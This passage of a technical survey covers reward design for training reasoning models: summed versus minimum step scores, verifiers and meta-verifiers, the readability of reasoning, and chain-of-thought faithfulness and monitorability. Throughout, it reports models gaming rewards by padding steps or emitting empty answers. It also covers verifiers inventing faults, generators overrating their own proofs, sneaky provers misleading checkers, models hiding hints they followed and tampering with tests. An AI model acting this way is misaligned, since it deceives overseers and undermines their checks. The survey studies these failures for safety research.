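where π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is specialist *i*, *w*ᵢ is that specialist's weight, and *D*_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

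Suppose the student reaches the point in the bird problem where it must add or subtract the northward flight. It gives adding a probability of 60%, and the mathematics specialist gives it 10%. The loss at that word is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75, and it falls to zero if the student's probabilities come to match the specialist's. The student therefore gets feedback at the step where it was likely to go wrong, although nobody labelled that step. The feedback measures how closely the student matches the specialist, not whether the step is valid, and the specialist itself learned largely from whether its final answers were right.

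## Training methods that combine step and result signals

When every attempt at a problem fails, checking the final answers gives a model nothing to learn from. Scoring each step still separates better attempts from worse ones, but it can reward steps that don't help reach a correct answer. Several groups have therefore tried to combine the two signals.

### Adding the rewards together

The simplest combination is a weighted sum,

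total reward = *C* + α Σ *r*ₖ,

where *C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *r*ₖ is the PRM's score for step *k*, and α sets the weight of the step scores. Suppose α is 0.1 and the PRM scores solutions to the bird problem accurately:

| Solution | Result | Sum of step scores | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, four steps | 1 | 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 | 1.36 |
| Wrong, four steps | 0 | 3 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.8 | 0.28 |
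| Wrong, with 12 easy steps added | 0 | 2.8 + 12 × 0.95 = 14.2 | 1.42 |

The added steps might be true but unhelpful statements, such as that the bird has two homes or that 10 hours is longer than 2. With twelve of them, the wrong solution gets a higher total reward than the right one. This happens even though the PRM scores each step correctly, because the total is a sum of step scores and has no upper limit.

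In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems and found that adding step scores to the reward made it less accurate than training on answers alone. Its solutions also grew much longer. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which the process reward model (PRM) scored 0.98, and "Solve", which scored 0.93. It then added steps containing only a single word or an emoji, for a total of 146 steps.

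Averaging the step scores limits the gain from padding. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried a reward of 0.4 times the share of correct steps plus 0.6 times a verdict on the whole solution. With accurate judgements, the wrong bird solution would receive 0.30 and the padded one 0.375, both far below the 1 that a correct solution receives. But padding still gives an attempt an advantage when every attempt in its group fails, because GRPO compares the attempts with each other. Some models learned to split their work into far too many steps, and others merged everything into one step.

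Rahman and colleagues got their best results when a PRM critiqued every step but the policy was rewarded only for the PRM's final verdict, not for the share of correct steps. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from known answers. However, the PRM was trained on judgements from a 32-billion-parameter model, so part of the gain may come from that larger model.

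Reward models can also learn to pad their critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes one that received a process reward when its critiques resembled human ones. Late in training, it repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

### Removing the gain from padding

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies, both of which made training stable. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so good steps get no reward and bad ones get a negative reward. The second, Delta, uses the difference between neighbouring steps' scores as the reward. When these differences are added up, the scores in the middle cancel, as in reward shaping, so the total stays bounded however many steps the model adds.

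Padding is harder to rule out when the good part of a failed solution still earns a reward. *Cliff* (2026) gives the text before the first mistake a fraction λ of the credit that a right solution gets. It shows that right solutions always earn more in total than wrong ones if λ is below about 0.3, but that λ must be close to zero to ensure that a wrong solution can never gain by lengthening its correct opening. The main experiments set λ to exactly zero. The second condition may be too strict, because a solution that gets further before it goes wrong deserves some credit. Only the judge of the steps, not the choice of λ, can distinguish that kind of progress from padding.

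Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the minimum, in a method called PURE. A solution is worth as much as its worst step, so padding can't raise its value. Each step up to the worst one is credited with that lowest score, and later steps get nothing. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores:

*r*ᵢ* = *r*ᵢ × exp(−*r*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(−*r*ⱼ/*T*).

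With *T* = 0.1, as in the experiments, the wrong bird solution is worth 0.101, and adding the 12 easy steps raises this only to 0.103.

The researchers trained their PRM on PRM800K and used it to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Summing the scores ruined the model within 25 updates. It learned to write opening remarks about how to approach a problem, which scored well, and never to solve it. Taking the minimum gave much better results. One test, AMC 2023, had a large effect on the averages, so the last column leaves it out:

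| Reward | Average of five tests | Average without AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Right answers | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| Lowest step score | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| Lowest step score, plus answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | 46.0% |

Most of the combined method's lead comes from that one test, where it scored 82.5%. It also beat using right answers alone with two other base models, by 2.7 and 3.8 points. The clearer benefit is speed, since the methods that used the PRM needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems.

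Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. After about 270 updates with step scores alone, the policy began to answer problems with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing. The PRM reads from left to right, so it gave these openings a high score without accounting for the missing solution. The averages above come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect this collapse. Checking even a tenth of the answers against known answers largely prevented the problem, because these empty or irrelevant responses never match.

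Answer checks can also accept bad solutions. In another run by Cheng and colleagues, with step rewards twice as large, the model produced a few long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses one signal at a time for each problem. The policy trains only on the results if some attempts are right and others wrong, and on the PRM's scores if all of them are wrong. Hard problems often produce only wrong attempts. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 46% of MATH problems and on 83% of those in a harder collection.

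When the PRM is in use, each step is credited with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The method then compares these credits within the group, as GRPO does with results. The researchers tested the gate and this step-by-step credit separately on the small model. These are its average scores on six tests:

| Source of the reward | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores, one reward per solution | 10.0% | 26.7% |
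| Separate credit for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Training on results alone gave 24.8% accuracy. The gate matters far more than how the step scores are used, since without it both methods did worse than training with no PRM. Agrawal and colleagues report an average relative improvement of about 20% over results alone, but most of that comes from one test that rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points, or 1.6 for a seven-billion-parameter model. A modified version of GRPO that uses no step scores reached 26.6%, so the case for adding a PRM is modest.

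The researchers also prove that the policy gains nothing from shifting or rescaling all the scores for a problem equally. The proof doesn't cover padding a single solution with extra steps. If one failed attempt has three steps that each score 0.9 and another has six, the first step gets credit for 2.7 in the shorter attempt and 5.4 in the longer one, so training will favour the opening of the longer attempt. The gate limits the damage by confining this effect to problems that the model never solves.

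### Updating the step scorer during training

DeepSeek had objected that retraining a PRM takes too much computation, and PURE and VeriGate avoid this by leaving theirs fixed. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, found a cheaper way to keep a PRM up to date. Their method, PRIME, uses the implicit PRM that Yuan and colleagues had introduced, which gets step scores from a model trained only on outcome labels. Reinforcement learning produces those labels anyway. Each round of training works as follows:

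1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks the answers or runs the code, and problems that are too easy or too hard drop out.
3. The implicit PRM trains on the results.
4. The updated PRM scores every token.
5. The policy trains on the token scores and the results, after subtracting the average for the other solutions to the same problem from each.

Cui and colleagues started from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to imitate worked solutions. These are its average scores on seven mathematics and programming tests:

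| Training | Updates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0 | 28.8% |
| Results only | 240 | 36.9% |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0% |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9% |

The abstract reports an improvement of 15.1 points, which is the difference between the first and last rows. Reinforcement learning on results alone would have produced most of that. The fair comparison is at 240 updates, where PRIME led by 4.1 points. In a longer run of 800 updates, it led by 3.7. The paper's other headline figures, a 6.9% improvement and 2.5 times the efficiency, refer to the reward during training. Each PRIME update took 680 seconds instead of 531, but PRIME needed only 40% as many updates to reach the same training reward, so it took about half the time.

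Updating the PRM was essential. A PRM trained on 500,000 extra solutions and then kept fixed was accurate at first but became less accurate as the policy changed, while the updated versions became more accurate. The best of these started as a copy of the policy and had no separate training.

PRIME uses the same labels as ordinary training on results but extracts more information from them. Its gain therefore fits Jia and colleagues' theorem that results can carry enough information to learn from. Like any implicit PRM, PRIME measures a step's usefulness rather than its validity, so it would tend to reward the false line in the mask solution.

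### Rewarding whole proofs for rigour

DeepSeek addressed validity directly in November 2025 with *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and rewarded it based on another model's judgement of the proofs' rigour. They collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, had a model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap scored 0.

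A verifier then learned to read a proof, list its faults and predict the score. If its output followed the required format, its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* is the mathematicians' score and *s*′ is the prediction. However, a verifier could earn the full reward by correctly giving a flawed proof 0 and justifying the score with faults that did not exist.

To keep the verifier from earning full reward for a correct verdict backed by invented faults, the mathematicians also scored its analyses, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verdict. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct verdict with invented faults earned little or nothing. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while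 the verifier's verdicts stayed just as accurate. However, the meta-verifier produced both quality figures as well as the score used in the reward, so part of the rise could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly but that are no better.

The proof-writing model, or generator, had a related fault. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found errors. The researchers therefore rewarded both parts:

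*R* = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (score of the self-assessment).

The verifier scores the proof. The score of the self-assessment is high if the generator's own rating matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier finds the analysis sound. If the analysis is otherwise perfect, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
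| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the same flawed proof, the generator always gets a higher reward for reporting failure than for claiming success. The weights also ensure that it can't gain by writing a bad proof and reporting that it is bad, since even a partly correct proof wrongly presented as perfect scores higher, at 0.50. The generator does best by finding and repairing the faults in its own proof before it answers.

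As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find and the mathematicians took longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each proof many times, the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, and the proof gets the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses support. If the meta-verifier confirms no faults, the proof scores 1. Unclear cases go to a person or are discarded. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a subtle error, and the analyses are independent, all 64 analyses will miss it only about 0.1% of the time. The process would still miss any type of error that the verifier never recognises.

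In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The researchers say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figures.

The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts marked these proofs. The scores depended on a large search, which started with 64 proofs of each problem, analysed each one 64 times, and rewrote the best for up to 16 rounds. The paper does not compare the model with one trained only on final answers and given the same search, so it is unclear how much the new reward contributed.

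This method lies between process and outcome supervision. The verifier has to read every step, and it gives no credit to a proof that reaches a true conclusion through invalid steps. But the generator receives one reward for the whole response, which GRPO spreads evenly over every token, good or bad. Lightman and colleagues classed such verdicts on whole solutions as outcome supervision. The reward also covers only the finished proof and the self-assessment, so it places no constraint on the reasoning that comes before them.

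### Graders that reason badly

A grader rewarded only for its verdict can learn worse behaviour than inventing faults. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProofVerifier* that randomly guessing whether a proof is correct earns the reward half the time. Their graders sometimes repeated phrases, interrupted themselves or gave a verdict with hardly any argument. Training reinforced this behaviour when the verdict happened to be right, and the model often collapsed within 5 to 10 updates.

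Their remedy was another language model that looks for such signs and cancels the reward when it finds them. This model doesn't check the mathematics, so unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, it would accept a fluent description of a nonexistent fault. The added model and a change in how the algorithm weights long and short responses were enough to keep training stable. The accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter grader on 238 human-labelled proofs rose from 72.5% to 82.4%.

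The training labels needed little human work. Three language models gave a total of five verdicts on each proof, and the researchers kept the proof only if all five agreed. People then checked samples from each source of proofs and rejected 12 of the 30 sources they audited. The human checks took less than 100 hours, whereas labelling all 20,904 examples by hand would have taken at least 1,200.

### Proofs that a program can check

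In a formal language such as Lean, a program can replace the verifier. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. A developer can give a reward of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else, as with a numerical answer. But a numerical answer can be correct even if a step is wrong, whereas a proof with a wrong step earns no reward. Adding true but irrelevant steps doesn't increase the reward either.

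This is an unusual kind of outcome supervision because the result that the program checks is itself a series of steps. The program does not check how the model found those steps, so a model might try thousands of dead ends, guess, or write false statements in its reasoning without affecting the reward, provided the final proof passes. Developers could also use the program to check single steps, as was done to produce labels for LeanPRM.

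The guarantee covers only the statement as written in the formal language. Lean would reject a proof that relied on there being two days in a day. But if the person who translated the mask problem had written four days instead of two, Lean would accept a valid proof that the answer is 24. Someone who understands the original question still has to check the translation. Producing formal proofs has also taken a lot of computation. According to Shao and colleagues, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof needed it to reach a silver-medal standard at the 2024 olympiad, although a later system, Seed-Prover, solved five of the six problems in 2025.

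A recent example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026 that was found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. A program can check a proof of that length step by step, whether or not anyone knows how the model found it.

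## How training on results changes the readability of reasoning

A model trained only on whether its answers are right earns the same reward for any wording that leads to the correct answer. In the bird problem, it could write "subtract the northward flight", switch to Chinese halfway through the sentence, or write "N neg, so 374". A program that checks only for the number 374 would reward all three equally.

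Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, state this formally. If *x* is the problem, *z* the written reasoning and *y* the right answer, outcome training raises

π(*y* | *x*) = Σ_z π(*y* | *x*, *z*) × π(*z* | *x*),

the total probability of reaching *y* through any reasoning at all. The model can move probability from readable to unreadable reasoning without losing reward, provided both lead to the right answer equally often. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the divergence between the text people would write and the text the model writes. They prove that outcome training puts no upper limit on it. Imitation does, because a model that keeps getting better at predicting a fixed set of written solutions has to keep giving that kind of text a reasonable probability.

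They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and infer that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning in order to keep improving their models. The proof gives only weak support for this, because the definition of drift includes the answers. Suppose people answer a problem correctly 70% of the time, whatever reasoning they write, and a model reasons exactly as they do but is right 99% of the time. Its drift is

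0.7 × log(0.7/0.99) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.01) ≈ 0.78.

At 99.99% accuracy the drift is about 2.15, even though the text of the reasoning is unchanged. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a change in the answers alone can produce this drift. But they argue that if a model reaches right answers from reasoning that leads people to wrong ones, the words in that reasoning must have changed meaning. They leave open how much drift practical training requires.

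### What holds the wording in place

Pretraining is the first thing that helps keep a model's reasoning readable. The model starts out writing like the people whose text it learned from, and the easiest way to increase reward is often to reinforce good reasoning it can already produce.

The second is a penalty in the training objective. DeepSeek's version of GRPO subtracts 0.001 times the divergence between the policy and a reference model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 updates, or about 25 times during the run. The penalty therefore limited how fast R1-Zero's wording could change, but not the total change. If the original model had remained the reference, the penalty would have pulled R1-Zero back towards ordinary text throughout training.

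Developers can also fine-tune a model on readable examples, as DeepSeek did for R1 but not for R1-Zero. Or they can add a reader to the training itself, which OpenAI researchers tried before the company released its first reasoning model. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that optimising solutions only for correctness made them harder for people to check. Their remedy was a repeated game:

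1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

The sneaky prover is meant to expose the verifier's weaknesses so that the helpful prover cannot succeed merely by sounding convincing. As training progressed, people working under time pressure became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's, so the same method can produce a model that is better at misleading people. The helpful prover's solutions were clearer but less often correct than those of a model trained on correctness alone.

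### Mixing languages

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese because its base model had learned from both. The language-consistency reward that DeepSeek used to prevent this in R1 was a simple fraction:

reward = words in the target language / all words.

A 200-word piece of reasoning with 30 words in the wrong language would earn 0.85 for language consistency. If a right answer earns 1, a right solution with that mixture gets 1.85 in total, while a wrong solution entirely in the target language gets 1. The model therefore gains little by giving up a right answer for more consistent language.

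DeepSeek tested the reward on a seven-billion-parameter model. Language consistency declined steadily during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, performance was comparable in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. The test covered only one small model and showed a loss only in coding, though later papers often cite it as evidence that readable reasoning reduces accuracy.

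Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, compared models from different stages of training on Chinese versions of 500 MATH problems:

| Model | Main training after pretraining | Solutions that switched language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | imitation and human preferences | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | results | 77.4% |
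| QwQ-32B | results | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | imitation and human preferences | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | results | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | results, with a language reward | 27.1% |

The models trained on results switched languages more often than those trained to imitate and please people. But R1 switched more often than R1-Zero, the opposite of what DeepSeek's account would imply. Li and colleagues think this may be because their experiments always used the model's most probable next token. With English prompts, the models trained on results switched languages in fewer than 1% of solutions.

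To test whether switching languages helped, the researchers blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English when the prompt was in Chinese. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on the MATH problems but improved on fill-in questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance examination. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found no significant association between frequent switching and accuracy, but results were worse when the switches came in unpredictable bursts.

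### Measuring unreadable text

Text that mixes two languages is still readable to someone who knows both. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose looked for passages that made no apparent sense. GPT-4o scored the reasoning of several models, giving higher scores to less readable text. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78. Removing the unreadable passages considerably reduced performance, which suggested the models were using them.

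The figure for R1 turned out to depend on which company was running the model. Jose had used a copy hosted by Targon. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with a copy hosted by Novita, and reported the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Each copy made three attempts at 100 graduate-level science questions:

| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
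| Attempts scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Attempts scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Of the 60 least readable attempts from Targon, 42 were wrong. On the questions where Targon's text was least readable, Targon's copy of the model was wrong 78% of the time and Novita's copy was wrong 48% of the time. A faulty installation probably produced much of the gibberish. Jose accepted that the rerun undermined some of the paper's claims, but still thought other results in the paper showed that models made some use of unreadable text.

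The judge is another source of error. Jose had also heard that GPT-4o gave high illegibility scores to reasoning that was merely hard to follow, and *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes similar limits of AI judges. A model can also score high without reasoning in gibberish. In *Training Qwen 1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, a small model rewarded for illegible text put a large amount of it before a perfectly legible chain of thought.

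Another way to measure readability is to test whether a weaker model can use the text, as Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) did in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They found that the traces of the strongest and most efficient models were among the least usable. A strong model may leave out steps that a weaker one needs, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the language was odd.

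### Familiar words with new meanings

The best evidence of odd wording comes from OpenAI's models. In its reasoning, o3 repeated words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow", sometimes ten or more times in a row. A subtler change may matter more when checking the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common and increasingly referred to people or systems that might be checking or grading the model. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this, because each sentence still looked like English.

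A co-author of that study argued, in a comment on the essay *The unintelligibility is ours*, which is about odd reasoning text, that the repeated words came almost entirely from later safety training, which trained o3 to imitate selected reasoning. If so, outcome training shifted the meanings of o3's words, and safety training on its reasoning made the text even harder to read.

Not all newer models have improved. According to another comment on the essay, which quotes the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.55% of that model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, but they were more common when the model was stuck in a loop.

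### Shorter reasoning

Many developers also penalise length, which encourages compressed text. The essay describes an example from DeepSeek V3.2, which was trained with both a length penalty and a language-consistency reward. As the model worked out the order of events named after animals, it increasingly dropped verbs and the spaces after commas, and it abbreviated the animals' names.

The abbreviations did not save tokens. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, and the same passage with the words written out took 89. V3.2 also wrote a Chinese character that is pronounced like the correct one, a mistake typical of people who type by sound. The essay concludes that the model was imitating people's hurried notes, not inventing a more efficient language.

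A length penalty can also remove unnecessary text. Liu et al. (2026), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-Based Reward Shaping*, cut a model's token use by 64% and raised its AIME 2024 score by 5.3 points. The shorter reasoning contained fewer redundant self-checks.

### Explanations for the drift

1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, sets out six possible causes, which can occur together, and what each one predicts:

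| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A more efficient language | Removing the odd text greatly reduces performance |
| A by-product of successful solutions | Removing it has little or no effect |
| Filler that breaks up repetitive reasoning | It comes in long blocks, and removing it does some harm |
| Deliberate hiding | It is more common where people might be checking |
| Random drift | Penalising it during training costs nothing |
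| A conflict between learned habits | It appears mainly on unusual questions |

Deliberate hiding is the explanation with the least support. When o3 answered science questions, the word "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in its reasoning as in ordinary text. In tests of its alignment, the word was 6,943 times as common. If o3 had used the word to hide something, it should have used it more in the alignment tests.

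The by-product explanation follows from how GRPO assigns credit, which rewards a stray phrase in a correct solution as much as the decisive step. If the phrase neither helps nor hurts, its average advantage over many solutions is zero, so training does not consistently remove it, and it can become common by chance. Meta's researchers report a similar pattern in CWM, a coding model, in a passage quoted in the comments on 1a3orn's post. They found that gibberish usually lowers the reward and declines early in training, but can increase later when some solutions that contain it succeed.

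Li and colleagues' blocking experiment and Jose's removal test are the main evidence that odd language in a model's reasoning is useful shorthand. Both changed the text of a model that had already finished training. A model that has learned to write certain words may do worse without them even if they never carried any information. Training a second model under a penalty for odd language is a fairer test, because that model can learn to use other words during training. DeepSeek ran this kind of test in its language-consistency experiment, and performance dropped only slightly.

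Sullivan and Koller tested when drift occurs. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, either on answers or by imitating written solutions, with five runs of each. Other small models then tried to guess the final answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. When Llama and Gemma were trained on answers, their reasoning was harder for these other models to follow, even at similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve them. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes with learning new tasks, although three models from different families are limited evidence for this.

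The separate Llama and Gemma runs were also worse at following each other's reasoning than the imitation-trained runs were. This fits random drift or by-products better than a single efficient shorthand, which one might expect the runs to share.

Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret because graders saw some models' written reasoning during training. Redwood Research notes in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of three recent models to graders in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Graders also saw the reasoning in some of OpenAI's runs. Anthropic's models tend to reason in ordinary English, which some commenters took as a sign that training on results need not cause drift, but exposure to graders may have helped keep some of that reasoning readable.

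## Whether written steps show how the model reached its answer

Rewarding written steps can change how a model reaches its answer only if the model uses those steps. If it computes the answer internally and then writes an argument to fit, training on step labels may improve the argument without changing how the model reaches the answer.

Suppose someone adds a line to the bird problem saying that a professor thinks the answer is 446, and a model that used to answer 374 switches to 446. Its written reasoning might give the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer, which would show a reader the real cause. Or it might add up all three flights without mentioning the professor, and the sum would look like the reason for the answer when it was only a plausible justification.

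Researchers use different tests for whether a model's written reasoning mentions what caused its answer and whether the answer depends on writing that reasoning out. On a long problem, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing down intermediate results. But a model that needs to write out the three distances can still omit why it added them all. The same answer might also have come without any writing from a model that credits the professor.

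### Planting hints and altering steps

To test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, researchers ask the same question with and without a cue that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. In one test from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in the example questions so that the right answer was always (A). The models began to favour (A) on new questions and wrote arguments for it. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

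Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its written steps by altering the steps and letting the model finish. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with dots. The effect varied widely between tasks, and larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most of them. Dots did not improve accuracy the way real reasoning did, so the benefit apparently came from the content of the steps and not just from the extra computation that more tokens allow. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one, because the model may have relied on its steps and still corrected an inserted mistake.

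Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave the hint test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

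The researchers also tracked faithfulness while training a model on the results of mathematics and coding problems. Faithfulness rose early in training, by 63% in relative terms on one set of questions and 41% on a harder set, then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively. They also built six training environments that rewarded the model for following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of problems, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

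Outcome training therefore made the model much better at using the hint but did not make it disclose the hint. But these tests are a hard case for written reasoning, because a model can copy a suggested answer without working anything out.

### From faithfulness to monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) argued that, for most practical purposes, developers do not need reasoning to be fully faithful. It is enough that a monitor, usually another language model, can use the reasoning to predict something specific about the model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. This depends on the monitor as well as the text, since a monitor that does not understand French cannot use faithful reasoning written in French.

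The researchers used three kinds of test:

- **Intervention:** they change the prompt, for example by planting a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- **Process:** they choose problems with only a few possible routes to the answer, such as ones that require a particular theorem. When the model answers correctly, they ask whether the monitor can find one of those routes in the text.
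- **Outcome property:** they choose tasks where a program can establish what the model did. If the model passes the tests for an impossible coding task, for instance, it must have tampered with them, and the monitor should find evidence of this.

In the intervention tests, the researchers tell the monitor that the model received the hint even when it did not, so the monitor has to rely on the model's output to distinguish the two cases.

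The score is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 95% of the honest attempts has a g-mean² of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, while random guessing scores 0.25. Simple accuracy would be misleading because models cheat at different rates. If a model cheats 2% of the time, a monitor that never flags cheating is 98% accurate, but its g-mean² is zero.

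OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that most of the leading models tested were fairly monitorable, though monitorability was very low on a test of whether models change their moral judgements to please the user. Monitors that read only the written reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

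OpenAI also measured monitorability during two of its own large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and did not materially fall afterwards, although the company had reasons to expect a decline, including limits on the length of reasoning. OpenAI cautions that it measured only two runs and that much larger ones might turn out differently.

Model size had a clearer effect. The researchers trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold. They found that developers could often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, which greatly improves monitorability and slightly reduces capability. They call the lost capability and the extra computation a monitorability tax. The estimate is rough because they trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

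Asking the models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way, also helped. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning they wrote before replying, so they apparently disclosed less in their replies to the user than in their reasoning.

### How far outcome training helps

The early improvement looks like a free benefit of training on results, since nobody rewards the model for being easy to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how general it is. They trained two small models using GRPO, with rewards only for correct answers and the required format, and varied the training problems. These are the changes in g-mean², averaged over both models:

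| Training problems | Best gain in updates 0–300 | Further gain in updates 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came in the first 300 updates, as in the Anthropic and OpenAI results. The gain was also uneven. Training the larger of the two models on science problems made it slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code. Monitorability also did not reliably improve as the models became more capable.

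The highest scores came from extra training on instruction following after 600 updates on the other three kinds of problem. This raised the larger model's best score from 0.54 to 0.64, but the schedule ran for 1,200 updates while the others ran for 800, so the comparison is not quite fair.

Xiong and colleagues link the gains to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. They did not find that answers came to depend more on the written reasoning. A planted hint is part of the prompt, so a model that attends more closely to the prompt may score higher by mentioning the hint more often, without relying any more on its written steps.

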